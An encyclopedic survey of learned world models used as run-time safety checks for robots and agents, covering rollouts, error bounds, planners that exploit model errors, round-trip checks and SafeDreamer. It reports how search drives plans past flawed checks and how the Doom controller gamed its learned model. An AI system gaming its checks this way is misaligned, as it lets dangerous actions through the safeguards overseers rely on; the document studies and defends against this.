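# Using learned world models to check an action's consequences before executing it

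## What it means to check an action in a learned model

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next states or observations of an environment from the current ones and an action. A system can use it to predict an action's outcome, then execute the action only if that outcome looks safe. Researchers have built such checks for robot arms, self-driving cars and software agents that operate a computer. Because the model is learned from recorded experience instead of built from an engineer's equations, a check can cover situations for which nobody has a formula. However, nobody can tell in advance where the predictions will fail.

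Definitions of "world model" vary. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) defines a world model as an action-conditioned predictive system. It distinguishes world models from policies, which map observations to actions, and from value functions, which estimate how well things will go without predicting what will happen. "Action-conditioned" means that the forecast changes when the proposed action changes. A video generator that continues a scene plausibly but ignores the robot's proposed action is useless for checking that action, because it makes the same forecast for a safe movement and a dangerous one.

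### From observation to decision

Suppose a robot arm is about to move a cup across a table, past a vase. A camera and joint sensors supply observations, which an encoder compresses into a latent state, an internal description that should include the vase's position. A policy then proposes a candidate, which is an action, plan or path that the system has not yet executed. In this example, the candidate might be one second of motor commands.

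The world model predicts the next state from the latent state and the first command. It then predicts the following state from that prediction and the second command. This chain of predictions is called a rollout, and its horizon is the number of steps or seconds it reaches ahead. A risk scorer rates how dangerous the predicted future is, for instance by estimating the probability that the cup or the forearm touches the vase. If the score is low enough, the arm moves. If not, the system gets another candidate from the policy or falls back on a backup action such as holding still. After a few commands, the system observes the table again and restarts the loop.

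*WAtcher* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, follows this pattern closely. Its policy proposes a chunk of commands, and a video component generates the frames that should follow. A separate network, Safe-Guard, takes as input the current views, the generated frames, the robot's state and the commands. It returns a risk score between 0 and 1 for each command and another for the whole chunk. Safe-Guard is partly independent of the policy because it uses none of the policy's internal features, but the generated frames still come from the same model that proposed the commands.

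Other checks use many rollouts instead of one. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) checks agents that learn to play video games by trial and reward. Before each action, the method samples 512 rollouts and calculates the share without a safety violation. The true probability of avoiding a violation must be at least 0.9, but the method adds a margin of 0.09 for estimation error, so at least 507 of the 512 rollouts must be free of violations. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations picks the action.

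A rollout also needs a rule for choosing the actions after the candidate. The 2023 method uses the agent's ordinary policy. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) switches to the backup policy immediately after the candidate. This tests whether the system could still recover after that one action, which seems the better test for a check that will run again at the next step.

The final decision can be how much of a plan to execute, not just whether to execute it. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) describes a verifier that compares the latest observation with the predicted frames while the robot is partway through a chunk. The robot continues if the resulting score reaches a threshold and otherwise replans. In *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), a world model predicts the outcomes of several candidates, and the disagreement among those outcomes determines how many commands the robot executes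 before it looks again. Both methods measure whether a plan is still reliable, not whether it is dangerous, so the predicted outcomes can agree perfectly even when the vase breaks in all of them.

### How each stage fails on its own

Suppose the arm knocks the vase over despite the check. The camera frame may have been half a second old, and somebody had moved the vase since. Or the frame was current, but the encoder missed the vase because it is clear glass against a pale wall. If the encoder did capture the vase, the world model may have predicted the gripper's path well but the elbow's badly. Even if the whole prediction was accurate, the risk scorer may have counted only spilled water as harm. Or the decision was sound, but the motors responded late.

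*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, divides the loop into six stages, which are roughly: what the system observes, how it represents and remembers the current situation, what future it predicts, how it judges and picks a plan, how it carries out the plan, and how feedback from the outcome changes the system. The feedback stage is easy to overlook. When a backup action replaces a candidate, the log has to record the action the robot actually took. If the log pairs the outcome with the rejected candidate instead, the next version of the model learns to attribute the backup action's outcome to the candidate.

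One rule for tracing a failure is to find the earliest stage at which a safety-relevant item went wrong and treat later errors as its effects. This helps identify which component to fix, since a better video model won't help a risk scorer whose list of harms is incomplete. The rule requires records that many experiments don't keep, because a collision alone isn't enough to tell whether the encoder, the rollout or the scorer failed first.

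### Neighbouring methods

A run-time check judges each candidate action just before the system executes it. On a robot, the check is often a safety filter, which replaces an action judged unsafe with a backup action. On a software agent, it is usually called a guardrail, and it blocks such an action or sends it back for revision. Each rollout starts from a fresh observation and usually covers a short stretch of the future, but the check may have to finish within a fraction of a second.

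A pre-release test runs a whole policy in a learned simulator before anyone uses the policy in the real world. The test has to run in closed loop, meaning that the policy's actions change what it observes next, and a rollout may have to last for an entire task with no real observations to correct it. There is plenty of time to run the test, but a mistake can let through a bad policy that will act many thousands of times, rather than the one bad action that a mistake in a run-time check lets through.

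Developers also use world models to train policies on imagined data. Such a policy may never query the model once it is in use, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can still keep the biases of that data. Because nobody has checked the policy's individual actions, good results from training in imagination are weak evidence that a run-time check built on the same model would work.

A hand-built simulator also predicts the consequences of actions, but from physical laws and measured properties. For the cup and the vase, an engineer would have to enter shapes, masses and friction. These assumptions can be inspected, whereas a learned model depends on a less visible one, that its training data resemble the case at hand. Classical shields, an older family of run-time checks from formal verification, also need the safety-relevant dynamics in advance, but they offer strict guarantees. Goodall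 and Belardinelli gave up those guarantees in 2023 to handle cases where nobody has written down the dynamics.

The alternative that needs the least computation is a reactive rule that uses only the present state, such as stopping if the gripper comes within five centimetres of the vase. Rollout errors cannot affect this rule, but by the time it applies, the arm may be moving too fast to stop. A drawing in the same 2023 paper shows a robot near two vats of acid, one of them at the end of a conveyor belt. With a look-ahead of two squares, the robot can avoid the nearer vat, but it cannot tell that once it steps onto the belt, it will end up in the other one. To be useful, the look-ahead has to be long enough to include the harm that an action makes unavoidable.

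### Kinds of world model and where they came from

Latent models run their rollouts in latent states without having to generate images, and they are fast enough for hundreds of rollouts per decision. Goodall and Belardinelli use one such model, DreamerV3. However, a person cannot look at a latent state and see whether the vase is in it. Video models predict images, which people and risk scorers can inspect, although a realistic image can still show the wrong physics. Spatial models, such as OccWorld for driving, predict which parts of three-dimensional space objects will occupy. They represent geometry explicitly but may miss rare or hidden objects.

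Wang and colleagues add two more families that overlap with these. Models in the first, such as the game-playing program MuZero, predict only what matters for the reward, so they may leave out a fact that matters only for safety. Models in the second, called hybrid models, predict future states and actions together, as WAtcher does. Their list does not include language models, which can also serve as world models. Given a description of a web page and a proposed click, a language model predicts in words what the click will change. Text suits software agents because their actions have consequences that pixels represent poorly, such as a sent email or a deleted file.

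Schmidhuber (2015), in *On Learning to Think*, dates the first pairing of a recurrent controller with a recurrent predictive model to 1990. The purpose was to rehearse actions through "mental" trials, which take fewer resources than real ones. Prediction from camera images became practical for robots much later. Finn, Goodfellow and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction*, recorded about 1.5 million video frames of ten robot arms pushing hundreds of objects around in bins. They trained a network to predict how pixels would move given the arm's future commands, and described the result as a "visual imagination" of different futures. They trained it on sequences of 8 future steps and tested it on up to 18 by feeding its own predictions back in. Prediction quality fell as the rollout grew longer. They measured how closely predicted frames matched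 real ones, but did not yet use the predictions to choose actions.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, then replaced the training environment with a learned model. In one experiment, a small controller had to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom. One network compressed each frame to 64 numbers, and another predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die, making it an early relative of today's risk scorers. The controller trained entirely on these predictions. In the real game, it survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to solve the task. Other controllers in these experiments did well in the model only because its predictions were wrong. This is model exploitation, the tendency of a search to choose actions whose outcomes the model wrongly predicts to be good.

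### Why average accuracy misleads

A check can miss a dangerous action by passing it as safe, or raise a false alarm by flagging a safe action as dangerous. Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the check flags, so a recall of 0.9 means that it misses one dangerous action in ten.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the check judges correctly, hides the difference when danger is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 situations are dangerous. A model that always predicts safety is right 9,990 times, which is an accuracy of 99.9%, and its recall is zero. Now take a model that flags 100 situations, among them 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. It makes 91 false alarms and one miss, so its accuracy is only 99.08%. By accuracy the useless model wins. For a robot beside a vase the other one is plainly better, unless 91 needless stops are so costly that the owner switches the check off. (Ten dangerous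 cases are also too few to measure recall with any precision.)

Average image error has the same weakness. Finn and colleagues worked with frames of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 pixels. A vase that covers 40 of them accounts for less than 1% of the average, so a model can lose the vase completely and still score well. Wang and colleagues propose counting an error as decision-critical only if it changes a safety-relevant relation, such as which candidates are permissible or which of them ranks safest. This is much closer to what a check has to get right, but it is harder to measure because it depends on the candidates and the planner as well as the model.

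A single probability of harm can combine two kinds of uncertainty without distinguishing them. One is randomness in the outcome, as when a wet cup may slip or hold and no amount of data will settle which. The other, epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If a vase has a shape that never appeared in training, the case is out of distribution and the risk score deserves little weight. One common estimate of epistemic uncertainty is ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several separately trained models, though models trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

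In a noisy environment, a model that outputs a single future usually learns the average of what might happen, as Schmidhuber noted. If the vase topples in half of the possible futures and stands in the other half, the average is a half-tilted vase, which occurs in neither, and a risk scorer may not detect any breakage in that prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber had their network output a probability distribution partly for this reason, so that a discrete event such as a monster firing could appear in some rollouts and not in others.

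### How errors grow over a rollout

Small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the predicted risk, and a short derivation shows how large. For a given state and action, the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Suppose this distance is at most *e* for every state and action.

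Start reality and the model in the same state, under the same policy. One can draw the two next states jointly in such a way that they coincide with probability at least 1 − *e*. As long as they coincide, the same argument applies to the following step. Over *H* steps, the two paths therefore stay together throughout with probability at least (1 − *e*)^*H*. If they never part, either both contain a failure or neither does. Hence, for the probability of failure within *H* steps:

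|true probability − predicted probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − *e*)^*H* ≤ *H* × *e*

Goodall and Belardinelli prove in RECREG, by induction, that the difference between the distributions over whole paths grows by at most *e* per step, which gives the same limit. Their 2023 paper has a similar result for the state at a single moment, but whether a failure occurs within *H* steps depends on the whole path. Both papers then derive half of *H* × *e* as the error in the failure probability. The halving cannot be right in general, because with one step, a true risk of *e* and a predicted risk of zero, the error is *e*, not half of *e*.

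If *e* = 0.001 and the horizon is 50 steps, the bound is 0.05. Even if the model predicts no failure, the true risk could be close to 5%, so the check cannot certify that the risk is below 0.01. That would require reducing the one-step error to 0.0002 or the horizon to 10 steps. This worst case is plausible. If the cup slips with probability 0.001 at each step and the training data happen to contain no slip, the model is wrong by exactly 0.001 per step and predicts zero risk, while the true probability of a slip within 50 steps is 4.9%.

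The bound assumes a good deal:

- The limit *e* holds for every state and action, including those that the training data never covered. Goodall and Belardinelli call their version of this assumption "quite strong" and suggest that the safety-relevant states may be enough. Those tend to be the states with the least data. An average error on a test set is no substitute for *e*.
- The rollout starts from the true state. If the encoder has lost the vase, the bound offers no protection.
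- The actions after the candidate follow the same policy in the model and in reality.
- The risk scorer recognises a failure whenever the predicted path contains one.
- No harm lies beyond the horizon. RECREG assumes that some finite horizon exposes every unsafe action, as when a car that is already too close to stop must collide within a bounded time.

Meeting the first condition by collecting data takes many samples. For problems with a finite number of states, RECREG gives a sufficient number of visits to each state-action pair. That count grows with the number of states and with the square of the ratio of the horizon *H* to the tolerable error. With a horizon of 50 steps and a tolerance of 0.01, the squared term alone is 25 million. Doubling the horizon quadruples that term, but the horizon must be long enough to include the end of the conveyor belt.

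However, the bound is only an upper limit. Many prediction errors concern details that have no bearing on the risk, such as the colour of the tablecloth or the reflection on the cup. A model that fails to meet the bound may still catch nearly every dangerous action, but showing this requires counting the dangerous cases it misses.

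## Planners that find the errors of their own model

The number of dangerous actions a check misses depends on where the candidate actions come from. A policy that proposes a single action doesn't select for the world model's errors, but a planner can. It tries many action sequences in the model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, which may look best only because the model is wrong about it. This is called model exploitation, and it can make a planner's choices worse the longer it searches.

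### The Doom agent that cheated

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to survive as long as possible in a learned model of Doom. In early experiments, it found ways of moving that kept the predicted monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller's inputs also included the prediction network's hidden state, which gave it an advantage like that of a player who could read the game engine's memory.

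They responded by making the model more random, raising a temperature setting that widens the distribution from which the system samples the next latent state. At a temperature of 0.1, the model was almost deterministic, and its monsters failed to fire no matter what the controller did. The controller survived an average of 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 time steps in the model, but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 of a random policy. At 1.15, survival fell to 918 steps in the model and rose to 1,092 in the real game. At 1.30, the model became too hard to learn from, and survival in the real game fell to 753 steps.

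Randomness helps because a policy that relies on one precise model error fails in many of the samples. But the scores in the model could not be used to choose the best temperature, since the highest score came with the worst real result. Ha and Schmidhuber had to find it by testing in the real game, which is a poor option where failures do damage.

The Doom controller learned to exploit its model's errors over a long training run, but a planner can find such errors within a single decision. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) called planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model", comparing it to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a classifier confidently give the wrong answer. They also warned that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model's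 errors.

### A search through 9,000 plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens with three latent world models released by other groups: DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. In their main experiments, the models predict one latent state for each block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks. The planner receives an image of the goal, and a plan's predicted cost is the distance between its last predicted latent state and the latent state of that image.

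The standard planner for these models is the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

1. Sample 300 action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Roll out each sequence in the world model and calculate its predicted cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Refit the distribution, so that its mean and spread match those of the 30.
5. Repeat from step 1 until 30 iterations are complete, then return the mean as the plan.

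The search evaluates 9,000 sequences without executing any of them. Refitting also amplifies errors. Suppose the model wrongly predicts very good outcomes for 15 of the first 300 sequences. They are 5% of the sample but half of the 30 that the planner keeps, so they shift the next round of sampling strongly towards similar sequences.

Most benchmarks report only whether an agent eventually succeeds, often after replanning several times. Tian and colleagues instead executed the plan in the simulator after every iteration, each time from the same starting point. On the Wall task, where an agent has to go through a door into another room, the share of 148 problems that the plan solved peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30. With 60 iterations it was 0.28. The predicted cost fell throughout. With LeWM, the decline was much smaller on two other tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on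 Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

The adversarial rate is how often a planner's final plan fails on problems that the planner solved at some iteration. Tian and colleagues calculated this rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some combinations used a related planner, MPPI, which averages all samples and gives more weight to those with lower predicted cost. The rate was between 14% and 68% for seven combinations and at most 8% for the other six.

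The rate somewhat overstates the damage from long searches, because it also counts problems whose plans alternate between success and failure. On Wall, 122 problems had a successful plan at some iteration, but the best single iteration solved only about 83, and the final one solved 58. By the paper's definition, 64 problems were lost, but searching past the best iteration reduced the number solved by only about 25.

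The Wall result also stems from an error in the released training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. It therefore underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 0.82 and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. Mislabelled data therefore largely explains the most dramatic example. However, they traced the cause only on Wall, and three of the seven combinations with high adversarial rates involve other tasks. Whoever runs a check is also unlikely to know about such a mistake when an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal it.

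Planners do not always exploit their model's errors. With DINO-WM, the cross-entropy method lost none of the problems it had solved on PointMaze, a maze task, or on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that its planner's predicted and actual rewards differed little on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at every step.

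### Why the model cannot spot its own bad plans

One remedy is to score the finished plan and reject it if it looks suspicious. Tian and colleagues tested how well such scores separate failing plans from successful ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than chance. The best of several other out-of-distribution scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

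These scores fail because the planner has already optimised the prediction they are computed from. In all but one of the failing plans on Wall, and in 95% of those on Cube, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real image is. A detector that uses only the rollout is therefore given a familiar scene with the agent at its goal.

Checking the actions helps a little more on Wall, where the failing plans contain actions outside the training range. The share of such actions had an AUROC of 0.63 on Wall but only 0.56 on Cube. Clipping every sampled action to the training range raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of actions were out of range before clipping, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16% afterward. The actions in those adversarial plans are individually ordinary, but the model mispredicts their combined effect.

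### How selection multiplies misses

Suppose a check catches 95% of dangerous plans (a recall of 0.95), and a search gives it 100 dangerous plans, each with a higher predicted reward than any safe plan. If the check's misses are independent, it catches all 100 in only about 0.6% of decisions (0.95^100). In the other 99.4%, at least one dangerous plan passes, and the planner chooses a dangerous plan because it has the highest predicted reward.

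In practice, the check tends to make the same errors on similar plans. If the 100 plans fall into ten families, and the check always gives the same result within a family, the probability that at least one plan passes drops to 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If all 100 plans get the same result, it is 5%. An average of five dangerous plans pass in each of these cases, but when the errors are correlated, those passes are concentrated in fewer decisions.

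The cross-entropy method samples more plans like those that scored well in the last round, so once a few samples land in a group of flawed plans that the check misses, the next round produces more of them. Correlated errors make this easier, because plans similar to one that passed will probably pass too. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the result as a search that concentrates on errors that are rare in the training data.

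A check on one fixed proposal is less vulnerable to the model's errors than a planner's search is. If the proposal is dangerous, the check misses it with probability 5%, provided that it resembles the dangerous plans used to measure the check's recall. But a system that rejects an action and then checks another is also searching. If a policy keeps proposing dangerous actions and the misses are independent, it takes 20 attempts on average for one to get through. Training a policy until its actions pass the check has a similar effect, as in Doom, but over many episodes.

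The same thing happens with continuous scores. If the predicted costs of 100 equally good plans contain independent, bell-shaped errors that average zero, the lowest predicted cost will be about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average, even though the model has no overall bias. Tian and colleagues found that error influenced selection more as the search on Wall narrowed. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20 this had fallen to 44%, so more than half of the predicted difference was error.

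Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, found the same problem outside robotics, in optimisation with learned constraints. A common safeguard is to add a margin large enough to cover the model's error on, say, 90% of random inputs. In their experiments, such a margin covered the error on as few as 17% of the decisions that the optimiser returned.

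They also prove that no amount of coverage on random inputs limits the risk of the decision the optimiser chooses. In their example, two quantities, *u* and *v*, each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum must not exceed 1. The learned constraint leaves out *u* and requires only that *v* be at most 1, so its error is *u*. If *u* is uniformly distributed, a margin of 0.9 covers the error at 90% of random points and tightens the limit on *v* to 0.1. But an optimiser that favours large values of both returns *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.1, which add up to 1.1, so it breaks the true limit every time. Raising the margin to 0.99 reduces the sum only to 1.01, which is still over the limit.

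The *H* × *e* bound on rollout error still holds when a planner searches over actions, because *e* has to hold for every state and action, including the ones the planner seeks out. But the model can still rank plans wrongly. If each predicted failure probability can be off by 0.05, the model can reverse the order of two plans whose true probabilities differ by almost 0.1. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as this kind of reversal, where the model implies that one policy is better than another when the opposite is true. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. For a relaxed definition of exploitation, it derives a safe horizon within which a planner can avoid them.

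### Reading the actions back

The repair that Tian and colleagues propose uses something that an adversarial image lacks, which is that a plan comes with its own actions. They train a small inverse-dynamics network on pairs of consecutive real images, encoded as latent states, to estimate the action that led from one to the other. During planning, this network reads the actions back from the predicted states. If the commands in a block add up to ten centimetres of movement but the predicted states show only five, the plan pays a penalty:

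new cost = predicted cost + weight × mismatch

They call this a round-trip check. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had already added such a penalty to planning and reported gains with four world models on six tasks, but it tries to recover every action. When the model predicts only one state per block of five actions, many different blocks connect the same two states. For example, moving left and then right can end in the same place as moving right and then left. Tian and colleagues therefore compare only the sum of the actions in each block. On TwoRoom, their network predicted these sums almost perfectly, while a version that predicted single actions did no better than guessing the average.

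The table gives the success of the final plan without replanning. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is for the mean plan, while the success figures are for a sampled plan.

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
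| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
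| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The gain on Wall, from 0.39 to 0.76, is impressive for a network that trains in minutes and adds at most 3.1% to planning time. A penalty on ensemble disagreement, a more established remedy, reached 0.61 on the same task. But the check brought no significant gain to any of the six planners with low adversarial rates, and success fell for five of them. Anyone using the check therefore has to measure the planner's adversarial rate first, which means executing plans that may fail. The gain was small on Reacher, where the actions are torques on an arm's joints and do not simply add up to a movement.

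The planner also searches for actions with a low corrected cost. When the search ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, success on Wall with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. That is still far above the 0.28 achieved by the planner alone, but it suggests that a long enough search begins to exploit the repair too. Boney and colleagues had raised this worry about their own repair, which uses a second network to penalise unfamiliar trajectories, because planning may exploit weaknesses in any such network. They argued that their type of network, a denoising autoencoder, would avoid the problem.

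Agreement between actions and predicted states can also be misleading. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) reports models whose predicted states made the action very easy to recover, although the same decoding rule failed on real transitions. Because the prediction network receives the action as an input, its output can contain information about the action even when the predicted consequences are wrong. Training the inverse network on real transitions, as Tian and colleagues did, should reduce this risk.

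Finally, the round-trip penalty works by changing how candidates for the same problem rank against each other. Tian and colleagues did not show that it could be used to accept or reject a single finished plan, as a run-time check must do.

### Retraining the model

The alternative is to repair the world model itself. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra et al., 2025) tests two ways to do this with DINO-WM. Its main planner follows the gradient of the predicted cost instead of sampling.

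Online World Modeling executes the planner's action sequences in the simulator and trains the model on what actually happens. Adversarial World Modeling needs no simulator. For each recorded transition, it finds a small change to the latent state and action that greatly increases the model's prediction error, then trains the model on the altered example.

With replanning, training on the planner's own trajectories left success unchanged at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall, but raised it from 68% to 88% on PointMaze. Adversarial training reached 92% on PushT, 96% on Wall and 98% on PointMaze, and raised success on Reacher from 42% to 76%. Each figure comes from only 50 trials.

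On PushT, before retraining, the model's error was larger on the planner's trajectories than on the expert trajectories it had learned from. Online World Modeling removed this gap, but the planner solved no more problems than before. Lowering the average error, even on the planner's own plans, is not enough if the remaining errors still change which plan the planner chooses.

There is no direct comparison with the round-trip check, which Tian and colleagues tested on sampling planners. On Wall, where exploitation was worst, Parthasarathy and colleagues measured 32% success for a single plan from the cross-entropy method with the original model. Tian and colleagues found a similar rate, 39%, with the same numbers of samples and iterations. Training on planner-generated trajectories raised the 32% to 54%, but adversarial training, which worked best for gradient planning, did not help (30%).

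*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) directly targets the model's ranking of actions. Wang, Gao and colleagues noticed that a slightly wrong action can match a recorded outcome better in the model than the action that produced it. Their training penalises the model when this happens on average. Success with LeWM rose modestly, from 59% to 65% on Cube and from 67% to 72% on Reacher.

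### From missed goals to harm

These robot and navigation tasks measure whether an agent reaches a goal. A failed plan on Wall leaves the agent on the wrong side of a wall but causes no damage. The adversarial rates therefore don't measure how often a safety check would pass a harmful action.

Errors in a planner's model can also lead it to violate constraints meant to prevent damage. Boney and colleagues trained a model of a chemical reactor on records of a conventional controller, then searched for valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. When they applied the plan to the benchmark process, the pressure exceeded its limit of 300 kilopascals. Thind and colleagues studied constraints that include the minimum pressure in a water network.

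The effect of a model error also depends on its source. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tests two sources separately in a small simulated task with a forbidden zone. When noise corrupted the estimated distance to the zone, the planner became too cautious and stopped short of its goal. When the distances were exact but the model had the speed wrong by 80%, the planned path looked safe, but the executed path broke the constraints in three of five runs. With so few runs, this is only an illustration, but it shows that even a perfect risk scorer cannot make a check reliable if the rollouts are wrong.

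A search puts less constant optimisation pressure on a safety check than on a goal. Every reduction in predicted distance to the goal improves a plan's score, but once the plan is below the risk threshold, reducing its predicted risk further does not. The pressure on the check arises when the most rewarding plans lie at the edge of what it allows. In two of the problems that Thind and colleagues studied, the learned constraint limited the optimiser in 64% and 70% of its decisions. A robot that can easily reach the cup without going near the vase would rarely be limited by its check.

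Replanning is much less useful against harm, because a second plan does not restore a broken vase. It helps in Wall, where an agent in the wrong room can walk back. The released procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations and then allows a second plan, which raised success from 0.54 to 0.88 without any repair.

Thind and colleagues address this problem by calibrating on the decisions that the optimiser returns. They run the optimiser on a sample of the problems it will face, check each returned decision in a trusted simulator, and certify a margin only if violations are rare enough. In their experiments, every certified margin kept violations below its target on new problems. The equivalent for a run-time check would be to measure its recall on the plans that survive the search. The guarantee covers one fixed procedure, so a longer search or a different planner needs a new calibration.

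## Safe reinforcement learning with predicted costs

A planner that only maximises reward will knock over a vase if that gets the cup across the table sooner. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore add a second signal, the cost, which is positive whenever something harmful happens. They usually state the task as a constrained Markov decision process, where the agent has to find the policy that solves:

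maximise E[Σ γ^*t* *r*_*t*] subject to E[Σ γ^*t* *c*_*t*] ≤ *d*

Here *r*_*t* and *c*_*t* are the reward and cost at step *t*, E is the average over episodes, and *d* is the cost budget. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less.

A separate cost budget spares designers from deciding how many delivered cups a broken vase is worth. But the budget limits the average total cost per episode, whereas the Hamilton-Jacobi safety values in some robot filters track the worst moment of a path. If each broken vase has a cost of 1 and the budget is 2, then, ignoring discounting, a policy may break two vases in every episode. It may also incur no cost in 999 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the next, because the average is only 1.

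### How SafeDreamer uses predicted costs

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added cost prediction to DreamerV3, the latent model that Goodall and Belardinelli also used. From each latent state, the model predicts the observation, the reward and the cost. The cost network is the risk scorer, and it learns from recorded steps that the simulator has labelled with their true cost. Two other networks, called critics, estimate the reward and cost beyond the horizon.

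One version of SafeDreamer checks candidate action sequences at run time by adding a cost test to the cross-entropy method. In each of six rounds, it samples 500 sequences, rolls each out for 15 steps, adds up its predicted costs and scales the sum to the length of a full episode. It discards sequences whose scaled cost is over the budget of 2.0, then refits the sampling distribution to the remaining sequences with the highest predicted reward. After the last round, it draws a sequence from the final distribution and executes only the first action.

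The planner scales the predicted cost of a 15-step rollout to an episode of 1,000 steps, so one predicted contact becomes a cost of about 67. The test therefore rejects any rollout that clearly contains a contact. Huang and colleagues set the budget above zero because the cost network predicts a small positive cost even for safe states, so a budget of zero would reject every rollout. If too few sequences pass, the planner ranks all of them by predicted cost and executes one of those with the lowest cost. Unlike a safety filter, it has no backup action for when every candidate is dangerous.

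The other versions use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, to weigh cost against reward. The agent maximises reward − λ × (cost − *d*), and λ rises when the cost exceeds the budget, *d*. A shortcut that adds 3 units of reward and 2 units of cost is worth taking at λ = 1, where the net gain is 3 − 2 = 1, but not at λ = 2, where it is 3 − 4 = −1. SafeDreamer's second version uses this weighting to rank the sequences that pass the cost test, and the cost critic accounts for hazards beyond the 15 steps.

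A third version trains a policy on imagined rollouts, using the same kind of penalty weight, λ, and does no planning at run time. Here λ responds to predicted costs, so a hazard that the model never predicts cannot raise it.

### What SafeDreamer achieved, and what came after

The experiments use Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots drive to goals, push a box or press buttons. The robots incur costs when they enter marked hazard zones, touch fragile vases or bump into moving objects called gremlins. Huang and colleagues trained on five camera-based tasks for 2 million steps each. The paper's headline result comes from the version without run-time planning, which does not check actions at run time. It earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method with a latent world model, at 94.3% lower cost.

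The run-time planner earned more reward on the button task, where obstacles move and a new prediction at every step should help. It did worse on the pushing task, where the best strategy is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box. A search over a few hundred short action sequences rarely finds that strategy.

Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with model-free methods, which learn without predicting what will happen, on two tasks that used sensor readings instead of images. The model-free methods reduced their costs but earned little reward. They had to keep costs within a limit of 2.0, whereas their usual limit is 25.0. The comparison therefore shows that SafeDreamer has an advantage when the cost limit is tight and experience is limited, which is an important setting for safety.

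Another baseline planned with the real simulator, so its rollouts had no model error, but it still struggled to stay safe on the button task. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its 15-step horizon and lack of a cost critic. Sampling only 150 sequences per round may also have contributed.

They ran the version without run-time planning in three driving environments as well:

| Environment and source of cost | Compared with | Performance, SafeDreamer against baseline | Cost per episode |
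|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing, skidding wheels | DreamerV3 | reward 763 against 775 | 0.04 against 580 |
| FormulaOne, barriers and fences | DreamerV3 | reward 25.3 against 32.2 | 0.43 against 56.4 |
| MetaDrive, collisions and leaving the road | PPO with a penalty in the reward | 100% against 72% of drives completed | 2.2 against 14.1 |

DreamerV3 ignores costs, so the first two rows show how much reward SafeDreamer gives up for safety. It gives up very little in Car-Racing and about a fifth in FormulaOne. The MetaDrive result comes from ten test drives on the same road the agent trained on.

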